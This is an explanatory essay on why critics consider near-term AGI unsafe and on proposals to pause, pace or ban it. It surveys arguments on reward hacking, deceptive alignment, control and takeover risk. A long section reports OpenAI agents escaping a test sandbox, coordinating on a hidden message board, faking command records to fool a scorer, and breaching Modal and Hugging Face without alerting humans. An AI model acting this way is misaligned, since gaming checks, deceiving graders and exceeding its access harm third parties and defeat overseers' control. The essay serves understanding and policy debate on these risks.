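# The case that near-term AGI is unsafe and that governments should slow or steer its development

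## AGI, superintelligence and what it means to slow their development

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Cognitive work is anything people do mainly by thinking, such as writing software, drafting a contract or planning an experiment. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several other companies are trying to build AGI. Many researchers, campaigners and legislators argue that the companies are moving faster than anyone can make the result safe, and that governments should slow, redirect or stop the work. In September 2026 the heads of the leading companies also called for a slowdown.

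Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. If developers build a very capable system but fail to align it, the result could be loss of control, meaning that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut it down. Some critics also warn of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing power over its future.

### Where the line for AGI falls

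Definitions of AGI differ in how much they require. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) ask whether an AI can match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They take their list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental skills based on a century of test results, and give the AI the same kinds of test that psychologists give people. A system must reach parity on the whole list, so one large gap disqualifies it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems researchers had evaluated by 2025 did not meet this standard, because they were strong on knowledge but badly deficient in long-term memory.

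Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, uses a test that covers fewer tasks but demands more skill, since the AI has to equal most human experts at "most intellectual tasks you can do with a computer". This leaves out physical work and dealing with people, which make up a large part of most jobs. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, called Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by this test in November 2026. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects all such definitions, arguing that human thinking is not general either, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

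The safety argument does not depend heavily on settling this dispute, because a system that could run a large cyberattack unaided would be dangerous whatever its score for long-term memory. But the dispute does make "AGI" a poor trigger for a law. A regulator would have to name particular tests or rely on a proxy, such as the amount of computing power a developer uses.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive tasks, a much higher bar than AGI. Most arguments about extinction concern superintelligence, while many about jobs, cyberattacks and concentrated power require only AGI or something short of it. The step from AGI to superintelligence might be short, because an AGI could presumably do AI research. Recursive self-improvement is a repeating loop in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign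 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the phrase may now refer to AI of any kind in US government documents.

### How developers build a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. Its core is a neural network, a long series of multiplications and additions whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers called model weights. The weights start out random, and software adjusts them during training; nobody chooses them by hand. Developers run enormous quantities of text through the network, which computes a probability for every possible next token (a fragment of a word). The training software compares this prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly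 to make that token more likely. After trillions of tokens, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, which takes a good deal of knowledge about the world.

Further training makes this text predictor useful. People rate its answers, and the developers adjust the weights towards answers that people rate highly. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. This works best in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, and is much harder where success is vague or slow to confirm, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains. The developers select for results throughout and never write down how the model should arrive at its answers.

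Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb is six operations per weight per token, two for the prediction and four for the corrections. A model with 500 billion weights and 20 trillion tokens of text would therefore need about 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take tens of thousands of specialised chips months to perform. Training produces a file of weights that is easy to copy, and anyone with a copy can run it on far less hardware than the training took. Proposals for restraint therefore concentrate on the training run, because a government can stop one but can hardly recall weights that a thief has copied or a company has published.

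An agent is a model running in a loop with tools. Ordinary software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model produces text requesting an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the job is done or someone ends it. Developers can run hundreds of copies at once on parts of the same job.

### What systems could do in late 2026

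METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, grades tasks by how long a human expert needs for them. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds about half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gave the figures for software tasks as about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The statistical range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to stretch it. (A 12-hour horizon does not mean that the model can stand in for an employee for 12 hours. These are software tasks, and half the attempts fail.)

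In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The gains are clearest where software can check the work. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI tests useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In September, METR (2026) had similarly judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step up on checkable tasks but probably unable to automate AI research in full.

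The results for office work are similar. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models the regular tasks of their own research group, Epoch AI, and marked the results as they would an employee's. The best two models met 65% of the requirements in October, but Epoch would have sent back or rejected every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models under test. However, the group had to drop one task, making basic charts, because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise with newer models, and none met the standard.

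Epoch is one small organisation grading the kind of work it does itself, so the exact percentage should not carry much weight. But its results and METR's both indicate that the systems of late 2026 match or beat skilled people on a great deal of work with checkable answers and fall short where the work needs judgment. They are therefore close to AGI but have not reached it. It is unclear how long that will remain true. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, noted that models could hardly program four years earlier but now wrote most of the leading AI companies' code.

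### Restraint and its forms

Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, separates three abilities a society needs to build advanced AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to develop new levels of capability safely. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a given development is. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues that safety progress takes time, and that if each new generation of AI arrives before people know how to make it safe, they will eventually fail. Restraint provides that time, but it is of little use alone. A halt without safety research only postpones the problem, and without risk evaluation nobody can tell when to start or end the halt.

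Carlsmith also distinguishes "red-lighting", which is stopping further progress, from "green-lighting", which is approving the next step once it is safe enough. Plans for restraint often cover red-lighting in detail but include very little on green-lighting. He prefers stage-by-stage approval to one long stop because he doubts that a stop would hold for decades.

"Slowing down AI" can mean several policies. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) uses the term to cover a general loss of speed (if funding fell, for example), a shift of effort towards less risky projects, and a halt to some kinds of work until people are confident it is safe. Supporters and opponents still misunderstand each other because they use the term differently.

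A pause is a temporary stop to developing AI above a stated level of capability or computing power. The best-known proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, with governments imposing a moratorium if that could not happen quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, to make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm, most of which required legislation rather than experiments on stronger models.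 They did not ask for a stop to AI development in general. No leading laboratory paused, and the signatories had not said how to measure "more powerful", which anyone enforcing the pause would have needed to know.

A failed test can also trigger a pause. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities should stop certain research. Other developers would hear of it and stop related work, and they would all resume only once adequate precautions were in place. The scheme depends on the tests, which is a problem if capabilities are getting harder to measure.

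Pacing means deliberately developing more capable AI more slowly than is possible. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that it "does not mean halting". Companies would take the time to make each model safe, and embedded evaluators would confirm that they had. These evaluators are outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access inside an AI company. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin attributes the preference for pacing over pausing to a fatalistic view in the industry that someone will build the technology sooner or later, which makes an indefinite pause look impractical and a slight slowdown look achievable.

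Pacing may be harder for outsiders to check. Verification, meaning how a regulator or another state checks that developers are keeping to a limit, is simplest when the limit is a full stop to large training runs. Those runs need many chips from a very specific supply chain, which, as Carlsmith points out, gives governments some leverage. Better algorithms are much harder to monitor, and they let developers do more with any chips that escape the limit.

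A ban legally prohibits building a class of AI system, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. The Future of Life Institute hosts a 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably. Unlike a six-month pause, which expires automatically, a ban of this sort stays in place until somebody shows that the conditions are met, which shifts the burden of proof to developers. Carlsmith objects that some advocates set the conditions too high, asking for something like formal proof of safety without considering the downsides of waiting.

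Requiring safety before release sounds milder. Governments treat new medicines this way, keeping them off the market until the developer has shown an outside body that they are safe. But a rule that applies only at release does not cover harm that models do during testing. Mascellino mentions four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems from Anthropic's test environments. Carlsmith would put the check earlier, making it illegal to proceed with development until a neutral third party certifies that the company has met clear safety standards.

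Steering changes the kind of AI that companies build. Anthony Aguirre, for example, proposes building "tool AI", which people would use for particular jobs, instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability. He hopes such tools could deliver much of the same benefit. Carlsmith suspects people would lose more than Aguirre expects.

Restraint of this kind has precedents. Grace cites the moratorium that early recombinant DNA researchers organised, which led to guidelines prohibiting certain experiments, and human cloning, which hardly any country pursues. She also notes that many people died while covid vaccines went through trials, so caution had a downside in that case. None of these technologies offered the commercial and military advantages that companies and governments expect from AGI, which weakens the comparison.

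### From the pause letter to November 2026

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute dated its pause letter. A week later Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, brought it to a wide public.
- Autumn 2025: The statement for a ban on superintelligence appeared. It has since drawn more than 134,000 signatures.
- Summer 2026: A swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.
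- 12–13 September 2026: Amodei called for pacing, and within a day the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed. Amodei wrote that the 2023 idea of a pause "made little sense back then", because the models of the time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and so gave safety researchers little to study in the extra time.
- September 2026: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence.
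- 29 September 2026: Six AI companies signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, which created no new legal duties.
- 5 November 2026: In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing at about twice their rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that they had found most informative.

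## Why critics hold that current methods cannot make AGI safe

Critics who want to slow AI down disagree about how likely disaster is, but most of them start from the same argument about how developers build these systems. It has five premises:

1. Developers train frontier models and do not design their behaviour.
2. Training strengthens whatever scores well, which can differ from what the developers meant.
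3. Developers cannot yet read a model's goals from its weights.
4. Tests on weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones.
5. If a sufficiently capable system had the wrong goals, people could not correct it afterwards.

Critics conclude that a company building AGI or superintelligence with current methods could give it the wrong goals, fail to notice, and have no chance to correct the mistake.

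*The Problem*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is the fullest version of the argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares is its president. MIRI says a system has a goal if it keeps steering events towards a particular outcome, whether or not it has feelings. Stockfish, a chess program, has the goal of winning in this sense because it keeps trying to win and changes its plans whenever the opponent interferes.

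As written, the premises show that nobody could be confident such a system was safe, but not that disaster is probable. The phrases "can differ" and "may not carry over" allow for the possibility that luck or good engineering prevents disaster. Critics and developers disagree mostly about how likely that is.

### Which systems the argument covers

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) argues that the danger comes from combining three traits: high autonomy (acting without supervision), high generality (working across many fields and adapting to new ones) and high intelligence (doing cognitive tasks well). Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks people can manage systems that lack one of these traits. For example, a Go program plays better than any human but only plays Go. A chatbot can discuss almost anything, but a person usually reads its answer before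 acting on it.

He argues that general systems are less predictable than specialized ones. A top chess program's moves are unpredictable, but it will certainly play chess. With a general system, even the kind of thing it will do is uncertain. GPT-4, for example, learned to predict text and gained abilities that its trainers had not intended. If a system is also autonomous, there is no longer a person who might catch unexpected behavior before it takes effect, and if it is highly intelligent, the effects are harder to undo. Companies want this combination of generality, autonomy and intelligence because it would let a system replace a worker outright.

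This explains why hardly anyone fears a program that only predicts protein structures. It is less useful as a boundary, because all three traits come in degrees and anyone who can run a general model can turn it into an agent. In March 2025 Aguirre judged that autonomy lagged behind the other two traits. That gap is much narrower now that agents finish software tasks that take experts many hours.

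Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, denies that current methods lead to AGI. According to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026), he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build "world models" at his start-up, AMI. A world model learns how the physical world behaves and predicts what an action would do. LeCun bases his case partly on a calculation reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). A large model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or at most around 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 2 megabytes a second through the optic nerve, or about 115 terabytes, so the child has seen as much data as the largest models have read. LeCun concludes that text alone will never produce human-level AI. In Seoul in October,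 he added that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere (IT之家, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026).

Bytes are a crude measure, since one moment of sight looks much like the next and text is far more condensed. Frontier models also learn from images, sound, video and practice at tasks. More importantly, LeCun accepts that language models do very well at programming and mathematics, and the results of 2026 support this. Cyberattacks and AI research require those skills, and neither requires a robot. Epoch AI found that the best models still produced office work it would send back. That finding fits his doubts better, although the failures came from poor judgment and had nothing to do with physics.

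Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and once led alignment at OpenAI, argues in an interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*) that even a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave people with very little chance of competing with it or controlling it. LeCun's objection is mainly a reason to expect AGI later. He could be right about robots and cars without such a system being any safer. If the next breakthrough is a world model, developers will train that too, so the same premises will apply to it.

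### Trained, not designed

When an ordinary program misbehaves, an engineer can find the faulty line and change it. A model has no such line, so engineers train it further and see whether the behaviour goes away. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, compares designing a learning algorithm to designing the principle of evolution. Bengio similarly argues in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that engineers decide how the system learns, but what it learns is too complex and opaque for them to rule out unseen intentions. In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre argues that a better aircraft implies a better understanding of flight, whereas companies can produce a more capable model without understanding it any better than the last one.

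Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* makes the main objection to this premise. It argues that a language model only predicts text, and that the parts of an agent that set goals, plan and act are conventional software that engineers wrote and can read. This description is wrong for the agents of 2026, in which the trained model writes the plan and chooses each step. Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that prediction and steering overlap, because predicting the physical world well might require running an experiment.

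### Where the score and the intention part

Suppose a company trains a model to write a program that calculates the tax on any customer's order. The grader runs each attempt on ten sample orders, and the score is the share it gets right. One attempt calculates the tax properly but mishandles refunds, so it scores 0.9. Another contains only a list of the ten sample orders with the correct answers beside them. It scores 1.0 and would fail on every real order. The company wanted a program that calculates tax, but the training software compares only the scores, so it adjusts the model's weights towards producing the list.

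The company notices the cheating and hires a reviewer, who gives zero to any cheat she catches. If she catches a share *p* of them, cheating scores 1 − *p* on average, which is more than the 0.9 for honest work whenever *p* is below 0.1. She catches the crude list half the time, so it averages 0.5 and training discourages it. But a better-disguised cheat that she catches one time in twenty averages 0.95, so training replaces the obvious cheating with the kind she usually misses.

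Bengio describes the same problem with instructions. A developer gives the system a goal and a written, and therefore approximate, account of what it must not do. This causes no trouble if the system can easily reach the goal under every reading of the rules. Otherwise, its search for a solution tends to find readings that satisfy the letter of the rules but miss their purpose, as a company's lawyers do with tax law.

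MIRI thinks the problem goes beyond cheating. Natural selection favored ancestors who left more descendants, yet people did not end up wanting descendants above all else. They came to want things that used to go along with survival, such as sweet and fatty food, and then invented junk food. MIRI expects training to give AI systems similar stand-ins for their developers' aims, which will hold up until a system is capable enough to find its own equivalent of junk food. The analogy is limited because evolution had no purpose and no means of inspecting its results, whereas developers can examine a model and retrain it if they dislike what they see. MIRI grants that deep learning is also much less random than evolution.

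Current models behave well most of the time. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, calls most of them "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he first wrote for colleagues in late 2025. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a more general objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he rejects the idea that AI carries fixed odds of disaster. He argues that the risk of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they hold it back, by choice or because the law requires it, when something looks wrong. He thinks developers can make the risks very small if they make the right choices.

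In the tax example, Amodei's claim means that the company can raise *p*. Developers have several ways to try. In scalable oversight, other AI models help people judge work they could not check alone. In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that a particular shortcut is allowed there, so that it does not learn to cheat in general. Developers also train a model's overall character, hoping that good conduct will extend to cases nobody graded.

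Christiano's view of such methods carries some weight because he helped invent the standard one, training on people's ratings of answers. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Hinton call it a temporary fix. Christiano told Patel that better graders would help for the next few model generations, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. According to Hubinger, developers can find and fix faults as long as a person can read a record of what a model did and tell whether it was acceptable. Once the work is too complex for anyone to judge, they no longer know what *p* is. He did not think the field had reached that point when he wrote.

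### Reading a model's goals

If researchers could read a model's goals directly, they would not need to infer them from its behavior. Interpretability research tries to explain what the numbers inside a model do. MIRI quotes two researchers who worked on it in 2024, Leo Gao of OpenAI and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who both warned against thinking the problem was nearly solved.

Aguirre argues that conduct alone is a poor guide. An employee can follow every order without caring about the organisation, and an observer will see the difference only when following orders no longer benefits the employee. By "caring" he means that people have good enough reason to rely on an AI system when they cannot check it, not that the system feels emotion.

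Interpretability is one of the developers' best answers, because it might keep working when behavioural tests fail. Hubinger points out that a more capable model can pretend more convincingly in a test, but is not clearly better at avoiding thoughts about pretending. A tool that detects those thoughts could therefore remain useful as models improve. Researchers can check such tools on "model organisms", models they have deliberately given a hidden flaw.

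MIRI doubts that this would be enough, because the planning that makes a system dangerous also makes it useful, so there is no separate "badness" part to find and remove. If developers train a model until the tool stops finding bad thoughts, they may have selected for thoughts that the tool misses, just as the reviewer missed the disguised cheats. That is a good reason to keep some detection tools out of training and use them only for checking, but it does not show that detection is impossible. Of the five premises, this one depends most on the current state of research, and more research time could plausibly make it false.

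### From weaker systems to stronger ones

Developers normally find out whether a method works by trying it. Advocates of gradual release argue that each model differs only a little from the one before, so users discover its faults while the harm is still small, and developers correct them in the next version. MIRI agrees that present models became usable in roughly this way.

Its objection is that a system's behaviour when it has no real chance of taking power reveals little about how it would behave if it had one, just as watching someone play a board game reveals little about how they would run a country. A system with the wrong goals would do best by behaving well until it could no longer lose. MIRI calls the moment when this starts to matter the "first critical try", because a failure would leave nobody to learn from it. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion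 to undermine governments*, Christiano adds that models can already recognise tests and adjust their behaviour to match what the evaluator seems to want.

Hubinger's forecasts suggest that developers can learn something about the risks by building gradually more capable models, though perhaps not enough. In early 2024 he put the chance of catastrophe from training on text alone at 5–10%. Developers then trained much larger models on text without producing a system that pursued aims of its own, and he cut his estimate to 1–5%. But he had always worried more about rewarding models for results on long real-world tasks, such as running a business, where gathering money and influence helps them succeed. He put the chance of catastrophe from that kind of training at 20–25%, and in late 2025 he thought developers had done too little of it to provide much evidence.

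How much researchers can learn from releasing models gradually depends on how much each model differs from the last. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book says one question they leave open is what will happen before the first superhuman system. If many nearly superhuman models come first, researchers get many chances to practice. *Argue about Risk Management Speed, not p(doom)* (2026) describes the bad case, in which a superintelligent model could do enormous harm quickly, differ greatly from its predecessors and be hard to change once widely used. Christiano thinks AI could go from moderate effects to superhuman ability within a few months. A company releasing models at that rate would not really be releasing them gradually.

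The developers' other plan is to have AI do the safety research. Hubinger strongly supports this but sees two problems. Developers would first have to align the AI that does the research, and a company in a race might not wait for the results. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, takes a similar position in a June 2026 interview that Reed summarised. He thinks the companies' alignment plans might work but lack compelling evidence for the step from human-level AI to superintelligence.

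### Whether people could correct it afterwards

A system that pursues a goal is less likely to reach it if someone switches the system off or gives it a different goal. Preventing both therefore helps with almost any goal, as does acquiring money, computers and influence. MIRI stresses that a system can have these incentives without a survival instinct. Bengio adds that people cannot count on making a deal with such a system, because deals hold only while neither side can be confident of defeating the other.

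Amodei disputed this step in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", which Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, thought more valuable for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei wrote that the pessimists assume a system that pursues a single narrow goal with perfect consistency, while Anthropic's researchers find that models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing. Yudkowsky replied that power is as useful to a system with a hundred goals as to a system with one.

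His reply works if the system pushes all hundred goals as far as they will go. People don't usually do that, and a model that had learned ordinary human restraint might not either. Hubinger thinks current models are still largely mixtures of human-like characters, but that enough training on long tasks would make them consistently pursue long-term goals. If he is right, Amodei's description is accurate for now, but the companies' own commercial plans could make it outdated.

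Developers can also use control, which means assuming that a model may be untrustworthy and restricting and monitoring it so that it could not do serious damage if it tried. Hubinger regards this as a second line of defence that works only over some range of ability. MIRI's minimum picture of superintelligence is well outside that range. It is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than people, which amounts to about 200 years of thought each week, though MIRI accepts that experiments and construction would slow them down. The argument is much weaker for an AGI that only equals skilled people, because its developers could probably still shut it down if they noticed the problem and no copy of the weights had got out.

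### Three views of the odds

Yudkowsky and Soares think disaster is close to certain. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that losing control is the default result of building superhuman AI (AI Frontiers, *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, 2025). MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments step in soon and forcefully. An estimate that high requires that training almost always miss the intended goals and that nearly all the resulting goals be fatal to people. For the second claim, they argue that most possible goals leave no place for human survival. But training starts from human writing and continues under human supervision, so it does not pick at random from all possible goals, and nobody has shown how far this narrows the range. Lawfare's reviewer also considers the difficulty of alignment an open question.

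Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Hinton, makes the more modest and more easily defended claim that nobody knows how to make AGI behave as its developers intend, but that someone might find out. He wants a massive effort to do so. He needs no estimate of the odds, because he thinks that when extinction is possible, those who want to go ahead should have to produce very strong evidence of safety. The weakness of this approach is that it leaves open how strong the evidence must be, and therefore when the caution should end.

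In Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, which he called "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge and anyone who tried to stop them would have as little success as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thinks a takeover would probably kill many people but would not necessarily cause extinction. He told Patel that in the next year alone, the risk of a takeover was closer to 10% than 1%, and the chance of superintelligence was about one in three if nobody slowed down.

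These figures measure different things over different periods, and all of them are personal judgments, because there are no past superintelligences on which to base an estimate. The disagreement matters less for policy than it might seem, since a one-in-ten chance of takeover within a year is a level of risk that would be intolerable in any other industry.

### Unsafe by nature or unsafe at this speed

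People who call AGI unsafe can mean either that no amount of time would make it safe or that developers are moving too fast to make it safe. The two claims require different versions of the premises.

| Premise | "Inherently unsafe" needs | "Unsafe at this speed" needs |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train and do not design | Any system this capable will be beyond human understanding | The systems companies are building now are |
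| Scores differ from intentions | No grader or training method could close the gap | Methods are improving more slowly than models |
| Nobody can read the goals | Nobody ever will, or it would not help | Nobody can before the next few generations arrive |
| Tests may not carry over | No weaker system can serve as a rehearsal | Companies leave too little time to learn from each one |
| No correction afterwards | True of any superintelligence, even a carefully built one | True if developers get the goals wrong |

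Hardly any critics argue outright that safe AGI is impossible in principle. Aguirre comes closest when he calls superhuman general AI "inherently uncontrollable", but he also says that perfect obedience is conceivable and that nobody knows how to achieve it. Even MIRI expects that safe ways of building AI exist in principle, but it argues that present methods would fail at any pace of development and that finding better ones could take several generations of researchers.

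Christiano and Amodei both hold that AI development is unsafe at its current speed, but they disagree about what to do. Amodei considers a stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely if they slow down enough. Christiano wants to slow down immediately. He told his Toronto audience that "our brakes are not good enough", and that companies should not train bigger and smarter models until they have the means to slow down later. In the short run, his position is closer to MIRI's than to Amodei's. But Christiano would let companies resume once they had the means to slow down, whereas MIRI would wait for a scientific consensus that superintelligence would not destroy humanity.

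## What incidents and safety tests have shown

If training strengthens whatever scores well, we should expect capable models to cheat sometimes, and stronger models to find cheats that their developers never thought to block. OpenAI disclosed such a case on 21 July 2026. During a test of hacking skill, hundreds of its agents escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the model-sharing company Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to.

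### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, consists of 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a string of characters that proves the hack worked. The agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. But ExploitGym's creators estimate that for 30–40% of the target programs, the specified flaw can't be used to get the flag. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reported that 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

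About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already publicly available. OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have because it wanted to measure what they could do.

OpenAI intended each agent to work alone. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found a way to leave messages where other agents would see them. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the flag for any task without hacking the target.

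Submitting those flags would have earned full marks, and nothing the agents did afterwards improved their scores. Some of them had read ExploitGym's research paper and concluded that a second check would examine how they had obtained the flag, so they spent days trying to fool a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not have. They tried to swap in easier targets, falsify their own records and find out how the scorer worked. On 9 July, some of them took over a test environment run by a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs and used it as a base. The next day an agent found working Hugging Face credentials, and on 11 July most of the agents on the board, about 700 in all, joined the attack on Hugging Face.

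The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, obtained some private data and got credentials for the company's messaging system. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol also put private test data into a public dataset. Nolan (2026), in *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, counted Modal as a second victim. However, Modal's technology chief, Akshat Bubna, said in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) that the agents had not compromised Modal's own platform. A Modal customer had let anyone on the internet run code in its environment. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

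OpenAI had several chances to stop this. Agents first left notes for each other during training on 12 May and first reached the internet on 26 May. An internal team noticed some of this activity by the end of May. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' activity crashed a shared server. Security staff rebuilt the server, which wiped the agents' message board, but the people leading the response did not know the board existed. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new board the next day. OpenAI uncovered the activity only after an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an intrusion.

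### METR's investigation

OpenAI let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, work at its offices for six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it acts.

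The agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined. A few refused, and OpenAI quotes one of them calling the hacking "clearly unethical". Only three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to help the others, for example by ending their runs early so that a script they had left behind could report what the scorer did. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained faked records of commands. Every fake the researchers found was a small, obvious test. The agents wrote that they aimed to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely wrote about deceiving people.

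OpenAI and the outside researchers differ slightly on the agents' motive. OpenAI says a primary motive was looking up answers online. Wijk and colleagues found that, in a sample of 100 agents, about 60% were mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30% were mainly seeking answers or other agents' attempts. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test and damaged Hugging Face as a side effect.

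The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the researchers had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They could not rule out that the model, which had taken part in the attack, misled them about it. OpenAI could also redact their report, though the researchers say they marked every cut that mattered to their conclusions. Their agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

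### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI locked away the research model's weights and paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release. On 26 August it was still holding back its largest planned training run. It is isolating its test environments more strictly, and it now requires monitoring software to read the chains of thought of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol that it trains or tests with tools. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also changing its training to reward models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

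Two of OpenAI's own tests suggest that such measures would have helped. When the company ran ExploitGym with the standing instructions and software it uses in ChatGPT, it found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had not run monitors on the July tests, but it later found that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This result may overstate how well the monitors would have worked, because OpenAI knew what to look for by the time of the check. This kind of monitoring also works only while models write their plans down. The July agents did so freely, even while falsifying other records.

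### Cases at Anthropic and elsewhere

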